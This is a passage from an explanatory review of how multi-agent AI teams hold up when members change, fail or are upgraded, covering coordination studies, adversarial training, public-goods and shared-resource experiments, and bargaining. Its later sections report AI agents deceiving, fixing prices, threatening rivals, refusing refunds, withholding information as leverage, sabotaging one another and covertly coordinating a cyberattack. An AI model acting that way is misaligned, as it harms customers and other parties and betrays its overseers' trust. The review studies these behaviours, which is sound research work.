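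Theorem 6 covers changes in team composition when rewards are not linear in capabilities. It requires only that rewards change gradually. Specifically, each agent has a number Lᵢ that limits how much the reward can change per unit of change in that agent's skills. The result is

|V*(old team) − V*(new team)| ≤ s_max Σ Lᵢ |cᵢ − cᵢ′| / (γ(1 − γ))

where |cᵢ − cᵢ′| is the largest change in any of agent i's skills. In the robot example, L is 0.5 for robot A and its skills change by 0.4, so the limit is 2.2, compared with a true adapted loss of 0.2. Theorem 6 assumes that both teams play their best policies, so it gives no guarantee for a team that keeps its old one. It also covers only the effect of capability on rewards, and leaves out its effect on which states the team reaches.

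Another result is that losing a member doesn't change the team's best achievable value if that agent's capabilities equal the weighted average of the others'. This follows from the assumption that the remaining influence weights grow until they add up to 1 again. The model therefore accounts for a team's average ability but not its size. In the model, losing one of four identical robots doesn't change the best achievable value, although three robots usually move fewer boxes than four.

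Mahajan and colleagues used QMIX, a common centralised training method, to check the theorems in a game where agents with different tastes collect fruit. The theorems' limits held, but the gap between the best policy and the transferred one varied during training. The researchers suggest that the transferred policy became more specialised to its original team and so less useful to the other team. If so, training a team for longer can make it less robust to a change of members.

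### When one missing skill stops the team

The theorems also assume that agents can work out the full state of the environment from what they observe, and Theorem 2 assumes that the old policy was the best one for the old team. The assumption most likely to fail is that a small change in ability has a small effect. Mahajan and colleagues use a hunting game in which it does fail. Four predators hunt an animal with a health of 5, and they catch it only if those attacking together have a combined strength of at least 5. Predators with strengths of 1, 1, 1 and 2 can catch it if all four attack. If the strongest drops from 2 to 1, the team can't catch the animal and may receive a penalty for trying.

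The team loses the whole reward for that animal, whereas a model in which reward is proportional to total strength would predict a loss of one fifth. If strength could take any value, a drop from 2 to 1.99 would cause the same loss, so no finite Lᵢ would satisfy Theorem 6. Spare strength matters more here than the size of the change. Predators with strengths of 1, 1, 2 and 3 could lose 2 points in total and still catch the animal.

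Rewards that are only approximately linear cause a milder problem. The approximation error adds the same amount to the limit however small the capability change is. In the robot example, an error of 0.05 in the reward would add 1.1 to the limit on the adapted loss.

When the reward depends on products of up to k of the agents' capabilities, the upper limit on the loss grows in proportion to k × 2ᵏ, which is 8 for k = 2 and 10,240 for k = 10. Actual losses may be smaller, but the theory does little to rule out large losses on tasks that need a precise combination of skills. A developer would learn more by testing the team with each skill removed in turn.

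### Equally able strangers

A team can also fail when the new member is just as capable as the old one. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they both get its reward, which is 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. If they choose different levers, they get nothing.

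The usual training method is self-play, in which one learning algorithm controls both players. The pair learns to choose one of the nine better levers and earns 1 point every time. But two agents from separate training runs are unlikely to have learned the same lever, so on average they earn 1/9 of a point, or about 0.11. They would score far higher if both chose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one an agent can single out without having trained with its partner.

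The Other-Play training method finds this solution. It requires a list of the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game that leave it unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. During training, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled version of the game. An agent that always pulls "lever 3" matches its partner only one time in nine, so it learns to pull the 0.9 lever. In the experiment, Other-Play agents earned 0.9 both with their training partners and with agents they had not trained with.

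Hu, Lerer and colleagues prove that if every developer uses Other-Play, no developer can do better by switching to another training method. The proof doesn't cover partners trained in other ways. An Other-Play agent would score zero with a self-play agent in the lever game, because the self-play agent never chooses the 0.9 lever. Even two Other-Play agents score 10% less than a pair that had agreed on a lever beforehand.

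Hanabi, a cooperative card game, is a harder test of the same problem. Players see everyone's cards except their own and have to play cards in the right order. They can give only a limited number of hints, so good players learn to read extra meaning into them. According to *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), some trained agents used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. A partner unfamiliar with this convention would think the hint was only about colour.

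Other-Play discourages such codes by swapping the colours' names during training. In Hanabi, its agents scored higher than self-play agents when paired with independently trained partners, and in preliminary tests they also did better with people. But Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on symmetries. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) explains how a later method, off-belief learning, goes further by first training agents to take past actions literally and then letting them infer more meaning from them step by step.

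### Cooking with people

Self-play has produced agents that beat expert humans at competitive games such as Go, but it prepares agents badly for human teammates. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to show why an agent can safely assume optimal play from an opponent but not from a partner. In the competitive game, the agent expects a reward of 3 and gets 7 when its human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it expects to earn 8 with its human partner's help, but they both get 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

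Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, and serve the soup for 20 points. The experiment used five kitchens, including a cramped one where the cooks easily collide and one where neither cook can make a soup alone. For each kitchen, they recorded about 16 games between people and trained two imitation models on separate halves of the data. They used one model as a training partner and the other to stand in for a human in the test.

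Self-play agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves and much worse when paired with a model standing in for a human. They struggled even to match an agent that simply imitated people. Agents that had trained with a separate human model did much better. The results with real people were similar but weaker.

People play less efficiently than trained agents, which makes some of this drop unavoidable but doesn't explain all of it. Carroll and colleagues estimated the best achievable score with the human stand-in by training an agent directly with it. This pair scored less than two self-play agents together, but far more than a self-play agent paired with the stand-in.

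A model of the partner can also hurt performance if it is inaccurate. Carroll and colleagues tested a planning agent in two kitchens that chose its moves by predicting the human's. The agent did well with an accurate model but could do much worse with an imperfect one, because it sometimes got stuck waiting for moves that the partner never made.

### Where cross-play stands now

Researchers still use cross-play, but recent work covers a wider range of unfamiliar partners. *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends *Overcooked* to teams of up to five, in which some members had never played with the others. Agents trained for this situation were better than self-play agents at balancing coordination within their own group and with unfamiliar teammates.

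In *NestRL* (2026), partners have unfamiliar habits and also differ in ability. In the original *Overcooked* tests, partners could be awkward to work with, but they could always cook. One *NestRL* kitchen has six recipes, and partners differ in which ones they can prepare. A divider separates the cooks, and every recipe needs an ingredient from each side, so an agent has to find out what its partner can make before committing to a dish.

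*ConventionPlay* (2026) uses the cross-play matrix to identify conventions. It treats policies that score highly together as following compatible conventions, and allows one adaptable policy to follow several. It also points out that some conventions yield much more reward than others. An agent can therefore match its partner's habits perfectly and still miss most of the available reward.

The problem also arises for agents that never trained together by trial and error. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gives language-model agents a tiny version of Hanabi with two equally good conventions and a safe option that scores lower. As in the lever game, nothing in the rules favours one convention over the other. Language models might still agree if their training data makes one option more natural. Hu, Lerer and colleagues deliberately excluded this advantage from the lever game.

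Tests with people remain harder to interpret. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that *Overcooked* scores were generally lower with human partners than between AI agents, and attributes this to differences in participants' experience with the game. The experiments also measured collisions per delivered soup, a more direct sign of poor coordination than the score. Agents that had trained with varied, imperfect partners collided with people less often.

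### Training with varied partners

The most common remedy for convention failure is to train an agent with many partners, so that no single set of habits works with all of them. The main drawback is that the developer must also train the partners. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) trains a pool of 16 self-play agents with different styles and skill levels, and then another 16 for testing, for a total of 32 agents in addition to the one being developed.

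Training on varied conventions can also help agents work with people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in one *Overcooked* kitchen. People paired with an expert human averaged 3.25 points, and only the agent trained on deliberately different conventions beat this score. The p-value was 0.045, which is weak evidence because testing four agents gave four chances of a significant result.

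An agent trained with varied partners can still fail with a person whose preferences none of those partners shared. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The agent had trained with a range of partners, but it ignored the person's choice and added onions, which made the soup worthless. Partners trained only to maximise the score can differ in skill and style without having such a preference.

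Van der Heiden and colleagues instead give agents a bonus that is high when one agent's next action would reliably change in response to another's. The bonus doesn't measure whether the response is good, so agents have to learn that from the ordinary task reward. With the bonus, agents learned faster and succeeded more often in three cooperative tasks. Calculating it for every pair of agents takes a lot of computation in large teams, because the number of directed pairs rises from 90 in a team of 10 to 9,900 in a team of 100. A version that needs less computation uses the team's joint influence on the environment.

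### Telling agents what their teammates can do

Theorem 5 suggests giving agents accurate information about the team's abilities as another remedy. Mahajan and colleagues tested this in the hunting game. They trained predators in teams with strengths (2, 3, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 1, 2), then tested them in new combinations such as (1, 1, 2, 3). Agents that could see their teammates' strengths did better in the new teams.

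The result reversed when agents trained with predators of strengths 1 to 3 were tested with a predator of strength 4. Agents with the extra information did slightly worse than agents without it. They had probably not learned what the numbers meant beyond the training examples, so a 4 acted like noise. This matters for upgrades because an upgraded agent is likely to have abilities outside the range its teammates trained with.

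Results were also mixed in battles from the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Information about teammates' health or accuracy helped in the easier cases, but information about which types of unit were on the team made little difference, especially when the agents had trained with two types at a time and were then tested with all three together. A developer who uses this remedy therefore has to measure abilities and train the agents on enough different teams for the measurements to be useful.

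### Training with failing teammates

A developer can also disrupt some agents during training so that the others learn to compensate. The simplest way is to pick agents and moments at random, but *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this leaves teams vulnerable to coordinated disruption. The paper's attack first forces one agent to take the action that is worst for the team. For the next three steps, it forces bad actions on the teammates whose behaviour would change most in response. A separate model predicts when the attack will do the most damage.

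The table shows average win rates in six *StarCraft II* battles. All the teams use QMIX and differ only in the attacks they faced in training. The "evolved" attacks come from an earlier method that targets one agent at a time.

| Attacks in training | No attack in test | Random attack | Evolved attack | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
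| Evolved | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Wolfpack | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

The ordinary team wins almost every undisturbed battle, so its normal win rate doesn't show how badly it does under attack. Training against Wolfpack attacks also protects the team against the two other kinds of attack, without lowering its win rate in undisturbed battles. Some older methods did lower that rate, one of them to 92.5%.

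The extra training still takes a lot of computation. Each team started as an ordinary team trained for 1 million steps, then trained for 3 million more, and the Wolfpack method also requires training the model that times the attacks. The attacks also must not be too strong. In one battle, training that attacked three helpers at a time produced the most robust team, while agents learned less well when it attacked four.

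A Wolfpack attack lasts only a few steps, after which the agents regain control of their actions, but a broken robot stays broken. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines lasting failures by disabling one unit for a whole battle. In one example, the disabled unit is the medical aircraft that heals the others. The damaged units retreat while healthier ones hold the front, and the team sometimes attacks the enemy's medical aircraft to even the odds. The team still wins. Although these descriptions of individual battles don't show how often the team recovers, they show that a team can lose a unique skill and still win if its agents find another way to reach the same goal.

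*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (2025) trains one extra agent to choose which teammate fails and when, and another to control the faulty teammate. This concentrates the failures on moments that matter. The largest relative improvements in performance were 116.7% in *StarCraft II* battles, 44.6% in a foraging game and 21.4% in a pursuit game. An improvement of 116.7% could mean a rise from 30 to 65.

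Some teams may need little of this training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) trained data-collecting drones under different failure rates, then tested each policy under a range of rates. Changing the failure rate in testing had little effect on each policy's success rate or completion time. This is probably because the surviving drones could take over a lost drone's work, whereas losing a predator in the hunting game can leave the others too weak to catch anything.

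As with fault injection in tests, training with failures may not prepare a team for an upgrade. If the robots from the start of this section trained with a partner that sometimes broke down, they might learn to check that it had arrived before lifting. That would also help with a faster partner, because the waiting robot would no longer count to three. But if the partner could now lift the shelf alone, the best plan would be to split up and carry two shelves at once, which practice with broken partners would not teach them.

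## Why stronger reasoning can raise or lower cooperation

In a mixed-motive task, an agent that gets better at learning or reasoning may find new ways to cooperate with its partner or to exploit it, so the same upgrade can help one group of agents and harm another.

### Bigger networks in two games

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with pairs of reinforcement learners in two games. In Gathering, the players collect apples worth 1 point each, which grow back after a delay. They can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a player from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but removing the rival lets the shooter collect all the apples until the rival returns. The paper treats frequent firing as defection.

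In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. Either can catch it alone, but each earns more if the other is nearby when it is caught. Hunting alone counts as defection.

Leibo and colleagues gave each player its own neural network to learn with and compared two network sizes. Players with the larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The researchers attribute this to which skill is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, a player can pick apples while almost ignoring its rival, but it has to aim to hit one. In Wolfpack, a wolf can hunt alone without watching its partner, but to hunt as a pair it has to find the other wolf first or wait for it beside the prey. The larger networks made the harder skill easier to learn, so players became more aggressive in Gathering and worked together more in Wolfpack.

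As an invented example, suppose that a player who attacks in Gathering gives up 1 apple in lost time and gains 3 if the attack succeeds. In Wolfpack, a lone hunt always earns 1 point, while a joint hunt earns each wolf 3 if they coordinate and nothing if they don't. Let q be the chance that the difficult action, attacking or hunting together, succeeds. Attacking then gains a player 3q − 1 apples on average, and trying to hunt together gains a wolf 3q − 1 points on average compared with hunting alone. At q = 0.2 both figures are −0.4, so the players don't attack and the wolves hunt alone. At q = 0.6 both are +0.8, so the players attack and the wolves hunt together.

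A tester could not see this difference in a payoff table. Leibo and colleagues treated each learned policy as a single choice and measured what pairs of policies earned. Both games produced prisoner's dilemmas, although Wolfpack also produced stag hunts under some settings. A tester who knew only that both games were prisoner's dilemmas would expect an upgrade to have the same effect in each.

Giving the learners a larger store of past experience reduced defection in both games. In Gathering, the extra experience helped players dodge the beam more than aim it. Players who gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. Where apples grew back very quickly, even these players did not learn to attack, since one player could not have collected all the apples anyway. Giving more weight to future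 rewards arguably changes an agent's preferences rather than its capability.

The learners in these games formed habits by trial and error and did not reason about each other. Language models can work out a strategy before the first round. One experiment with language models suggests that stronger models cooperate better, and another suggests that models trained to reason cooperate worse.

### Weaker models and shared resources

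GovSim is a simulation in which language models manage shared resources. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes five agents that run on the same model and each decide every month how much of the resource to take. They succeed if they don't exhaust it. The original paper, *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), reports that all but the most powerful models failed to reach a sustainable level of use, and that communication between agents was essential to success.

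A group can exhaust a shared resource without being greedy. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to 100 tonnes. Five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, 40 tonnes remain and grow to 80. After the next catch, 20 remain and grow to 40, so in the third month there aren't enough fish for everyone to take 12. Agents who think 12 tonnes is a moderate catch are therefore almost as likely to empty the lake as agents who don't care about preserving it.

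One version of GovSim calculates how much each agent can take before the resource would shrink if everyone took the same amount, and gives agents this limit in the prompt just before they choose. Yadav and colleagues cite this as a kind of prompting that makes groups more sustainable. It fits the idea that weaker models fail because they can't foresee the consequences of their choices. However, the prompt also leads agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do, so part of the improvement could come from that rather than from knowing the limit.

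### Reasoning models and free-riding

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern in a public goods game for seven agents. In each of 15 rounds, every agent joins one of two institutions, then decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into that institution's pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the members. In one of the institutions, members can then use a second allowance of 20 tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes 3 away. Agents can't talk, and the game relabels them every round so that nobody can build a personal reputation.

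Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes. When all seven are in the same institution, a contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to its owner. Contributing all 20 therefore leaves an agent about 15 tokens worse off, unless the others reward it. The prompts include these rules but no goal, so each model has to supply its own.

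In the table, the first four models are ordinary language models, and the rest were trained to reason at length before answering. Free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff per round | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0% |
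| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 69% |

Every reasoning model contributed less on average than every ordinary one. The o1-mini groups contributed less over time and eventually nothing. In their explanations, agents in these groups were 32 percentage points more likely to appeal to the game's equilibrium, and 63 points less likely to argue for cooperation, than agents in groups that became more cooperative. The contrast between Llama and o1-mini largely held with different numbers in the game and with the prompt told as a story.

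Cooperation by the ordinary models may be less secure than it looks. In one explanation, a Llama agent argues that contributing all 20 tokens will maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". Contributing everything does maximise the project's earnings, but it lowers the agent's own payoff unless the others' rewards make up for the 15 tokens it loses. We can't tell from one explanation how often Llama made this mistake, but cooperation that depends on it could end when a more capable model replaces Llama and calculates its payoff correctly.

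The results for o3-mini complicate the claim that reasoning causes free-riding. When only the model's reasoning effort changed, its contributions rose with effort, from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens. Its payoffs fell at the same time, so a tester who measured only contributions would have wrongly concluded that more reasoning helped. Without punishment, the average payoff would be 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed, or 45.6 at low effort and 47.5 at high effort. The actual averages were 43.7 and 37.0. Punishment explains the gap because each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from its target, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. The agents therefore lost about 2 tokens each per round to punishment at low effort and more than 10 at high effort.

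The high-effort and o1-preview results each come from a single run. Punishment doesn't always fail, since people in the experiment this one was based on mostly punished and still contributed an average of 18.3 tokens. All the models preferred rewards, but a group that relies on rewards has little defence against a free-rider who doesn't care about receiving them.

### How both results can hold

In GovSim, even a selfish agent has some reason to leave fish in the lake, because it can't catch any next month if the lake is empty. The hard part is predicting how everyone's catch affects the stock and agreeing on limits. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the smaller models in GovSim as exhausting the resource despite good intentions. In the public goods game, it is obvious that the group does best if everyone contributes, so an agent that reasons further is more likely to discover that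 it does better individually by holding back. GovSim is therefore closer to Wolfpack, where a more capable agent gets better at cooperating, and the public goods game is closer to Gathering, where it gets better at defecting.

The comparison isn't exact, because each agent in GovSim also has a motive to overfish. It keeps all of its extra catch but shares the later loss with four others. If the agents knew which month was the last, a selfish agent that reasoned well would see no point in leaving any fish that month. In that case, some improvement in reasoning might save the resource, but further improvement might help destroy it.

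In the public goods game, a good reasoner may contribute out of self-interest if the others reliably reward contributors or punish free-riders. But agents can avoid punishment by joining the institution that doesn't use it, and o1-mini joined it 72% of the time. One of o1-mini's explanations for contributing nothing was that this institution has no means of enforcing cooperation.

The two experiments mostly tested different models. GovSim compares weaker models with stronger ones, while *Corrupted by Reasoning* compares ordinary models with reasoning models. A direct test of the explanation would run the same models in both games and measure separately whether they could calculate a sustainable catch and the private return on a contribution.

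### When sharing costs nothing

Under the rules of Yadav and colleagues' information-sharing experiment, a selfish agent has no reason to refuse to share information. Ten agents start with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy, and only the agent that submits a task gets the revenue.

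The scripted group needs two rounds for each set of tasks, one to request and receive the pieces and one to submit. Ten agents with two tasks each should therefore complete about 200 tasks in 20 rounds, and the measured average was 204. Yadav and colleagues tested eight models, running each five times in a group of ten copies. They then automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system requests every missing piece from every agent that holds it, and the agents decide what to send. In the other, the system answers every request truthfully, and the agents decide what to request and when to submit. The table gives scores as a percentage of the scripted group's.

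| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

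*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found that o3 cooperated less than o3-mini, but it found no clear relationship between capability and cooperation across the full set of eight models. The correlation between the models' normal scores and their Chatbot Arena ratings was 0.16 (p = 0.71), with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.8. With so few models, the data are compatible with anything from a strong decline in cooperation to a strong increase as capability rises.

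The automated versions are meant to separate unwillingness to share from inability to do the task, and for some models they do this well. Gemini-2.5-Flash performs far better when its requests are automated but no better when the replies are, so it seems to share information readily but have trouble requesting it. With o3, automating the requests makes almost no difference, while automating the replies raises the score from 16.9% to 94.9%. The o3 agents can therefore request information and submit tasks, and their problem is supplying information to each other.

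Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of the private thoughts that agents wrote before acting for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's thoughts and in none of those by Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", and another planned to wait for replies before sending anything. With ten copies of the same model, every agent can end up waiting for another to share first, though withholding might be sensible in a market, where a seller who gives goods away has nothing left to trade.

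The same evidence is much weaker for o3-mini, which Yadav and colleagues also classify as unwilling to cooperate. Its score fell from 50.4% to 17.2% when the system made its requests for it. It is hard to see why this would make an agent less willing to answer requests from others. In normal play, o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests, although an appendix table gives 70.5% for what appear to be the same runs. Only 0.1% of its thoughts contained the phrases about withholding or leverage.

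When requests were automated, o3-mini answered 76.5% of them. It submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, down from 95.4% in normal play, and these failures to submit were not refusals to help other agents. As a rough estimate, suppose that a task needs four pieces from other agents and that each arrives with probability 0.765. All four then arrive 34% of the time, and after failures to submit, only 21% of tasks are completed, which is close to the measured score. This estimate ignores repeated requests and delays. Under these assumptions, unanswered requests account for most of the lost tasks, but failures to submit account for a substantial part.

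An agent might leave a request unanswered without meaning to refuse it. It might overlook the request among many automated messages, or lose track of its own tasks because it no longer asks for the pieces itself. A cleaner test would also automate submission, keep the number of incoming messages fixed, and check whether o3-mini still left requests unanswered.

### Three attempts to repair the group

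Yadav and colleagues also tried three changes to the agents' conditions. The first was an explicit protocol, with instructions to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit tasks immediately. In the second, agents earned $1,000 for each piece they shared, a tenth of the value of a task. The third, called limited visibility, removed some of the information agents normally received. The table shows how each change affected the number of completed tasks.

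| Model | Explicit protocol | Payment for sharing | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78.0% | +46.8% | +26.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64.4% | +20.3% | +113.6% |
| o3-mini | +25.3% | +19.6% | +29.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +20.6% | +9.6% | +3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +2.4% | +1.1% | +0.5% |

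Payment worked best for o3, as we would expect if its agents could do the task but were unwilling to share. It raised their output from 34 tasks to 100, only half of what the scripted group achieves. The other two models that seemed unwilling in the automated versions don't fit this pattern. GPT-5-mini gained more from the protocol than from payment, and o3-mini gained least from payment. However, the protocol doesn't isolate competence, because it also tells agents to send what others request. An agent that was already willing to follow that instruction might not have inferred it from a general request to maximise revenue.

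Limited visibility is the hardest change to interpret because it removed the board showing other agents' revenues, the public system messages, and the agent's record of its own earlier thoughts all at once. Hiding the revenues might make agents less competitive. Removing an agent's record of its thoughts takes away part of its memory, which is a capability change, and might also stop it from returning to an earlier plan to bargain. We can't tell from this experiment which of the three removals helped, or whether one helped while another did harm. A factorial design that tested all eight combinations of them could separate their effects.

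Some of the effects are also small in absolute terms or uncertain. The 114% gain for GPT-4.1-mini is a rise from 12 tasks to 25, out of a possible 204. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 132 tasks to 112, but the margins of error over five runs were about 10 and 22 tasks, so the change could be due to chance.

Longer games helped o3 somewhat, but it still performed worse than its less capable predecessor, o3-mini. The o3 groups completed 15% as many tasks as the scripted group in games of 10 rounds and 25% as many in games of 30 rounds. The o3-mini groups completed about half as many as the scripted group over 20 or 30 rounds.

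### Ability or training

The differences between o3 and o3-mini, and between the models in the public goods game, could come from their training as well as their ability. Tests by the company Andon Labs suggest that training can matter a great deal. In its Vending-Bench simulation, a language model runs a vending-machine business for a year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location, and Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel. The instructions encourage ruthless play. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on a later test, describes a prompt that threatens to shut down the less profitable agents.

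In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson links this behaviour to training Claude to resist adversarial agents. He writes that after Anthropic began this training, the model lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the Arena, and that these behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left the training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the company had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed it. The passage discusses the single-business version of the simulation and doesn't mention cartels or the Arena. It also gives no figures from a comparison in which only this training differed, so readers can't tell how much of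 the improvement came from removing it.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. The model no longer lied about refunds or used its control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

According to Anthropic, the change also meant that Opus 4.8 made less money, because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. Training the agent to withstand exploitation had apparently also made it more willing to exploit others, and removing that training weakened both tendencies. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 outperforms its predecessor on nearly all of the company's capability tests. A general rise in ability therefore coincided with less dishonesty in this simulation, which suggests that greater ability does not always make agents more ruthless.

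The next release makes the pattern less clear. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models. NeuronFeed's news summary *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. The increase, if real, could come from the new model's training or its greater ability, and these counts can't separate the two.

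Collective welfare leaves out the customers, so a tester who measured only the sellers' joint profits would record the decline in price-fixing as a loss. The same training could look helpful in one test and harmful in another, even if the agents behaved the same way in both.

Training agents to cooperate can also cause problems. Anderson discusses an incident in which a group of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI believes the agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work as subordinates of a coordinating agent. Competitive training may instead encourage agents to exploit each other, and Anthropic's coding agents have sabotaged one another when given conflicting goals. Anderson predicts that rewarding agents for their individual contributions to a shared task could lead them to hide their work or claim credit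 for the work of others.

Apart from o3-mini's results in the public goods game, Vending-Bench provides an example of changing how long a single model reasons. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 did much better at "High" reasoning effort than at "Max". At "Max", it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Andon Labs suspects that these tokens filled the model's limited working memory, since the agent condensed its record of past events more than twice as often and so lost details sooner. The finding concerns profit rather than cooperation, but an agent that loses the record of its promises to partners could also break an agreement without deciding to defect.

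## When only some agents are upgraded

Most of the groups described so far consisted of copies of one model, so replacing the model changed every agent at once. In a market, each firm chooses its own agent, and one firm may upgrade while its suppliers and customers don't. Agreements between equals often last because neither side can gain by breaking them or holding out for more. Upgrading only one side can change this, even if giving both sides the same upgrade would not.

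### The same total, divided differently

Suppose a buyer and a seller can gain $100 by trading but have to agree on how to split it. They take turns making offers, starting with the buyer. Each round of delay costs each side 10% of its share, because an agent can't do other work while bargaining. This is a version of the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, which *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) uses as one of its benchmarks for language models.

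Let d_B and d_S be the fractions of their shares that the buyer and seller keep after one round of delay. The buyer should offer the seller exactly what the seller could get by refusing and making the next offer, and the seller should treat the buyer the same way. If b is the buyer's share when it makes the offer, and s is the seller's share when it does, then

1 − b = d_S × s and 1 − s = d_B × b

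which gives b = (1 − d_S) / (1 − d_B × d_S).

When each side loses 10% of its gains per round of delay, they agree immediately and the buyer gets $52.63. The seller's firm then upgrades to an agent that can bargain with several customers at once, so the seller loses only 5% per round. The table shows the results, with delayed gains reduced by the cost of waiting.

| Who has upgraded | Buyer | Seller | Total |
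|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $52.63 | $47.37 | $100 |
| Seller only, and both adapt | $34.48 | $65.52 | $100 |
| Seller only, and the buyer keeps its old policy | $42.63 | $50.00 | $92.63 |
| Both, and both adapt | $51.28 | $48.72 | $100 |

If only the seller upgrades and both adapt, the buyer loses $18.15 but the adapted loss is zero, because collective welfare is still $100. A frozen test wouldn't reveal the buyer's loss either, since the upgraded seller would keep accepting the old offer. Collective welfare falls only in the third row, where the seller refuses the old offer and the buyer hasn't yet learned to make a better one. Once the buyer learns, collective welfare recovers but the buyer ends up even worse off.

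An agent can also gain an advantage by predicting its partner better. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), one agent trained against many simple opponents and learned to adjust its play to each. A second agent then trained only against this adaptable agent, whose parameters were fixed. The second agent learned to exploit the first agent's adaptation to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. But when two agents that had learned this extortion trained against each other, they became more cooperative.

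Speed helps when an agent can settle a matter before the others react. In Anthropic's tests of coding agents with conflicting goals, the most capable models often locked the other agents out first and negotiated afterwards. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Because all the agents in a run used the same model, we don't know whether a fast agent would also make a truce with a slower one.

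### Stronger and weaker negotiators

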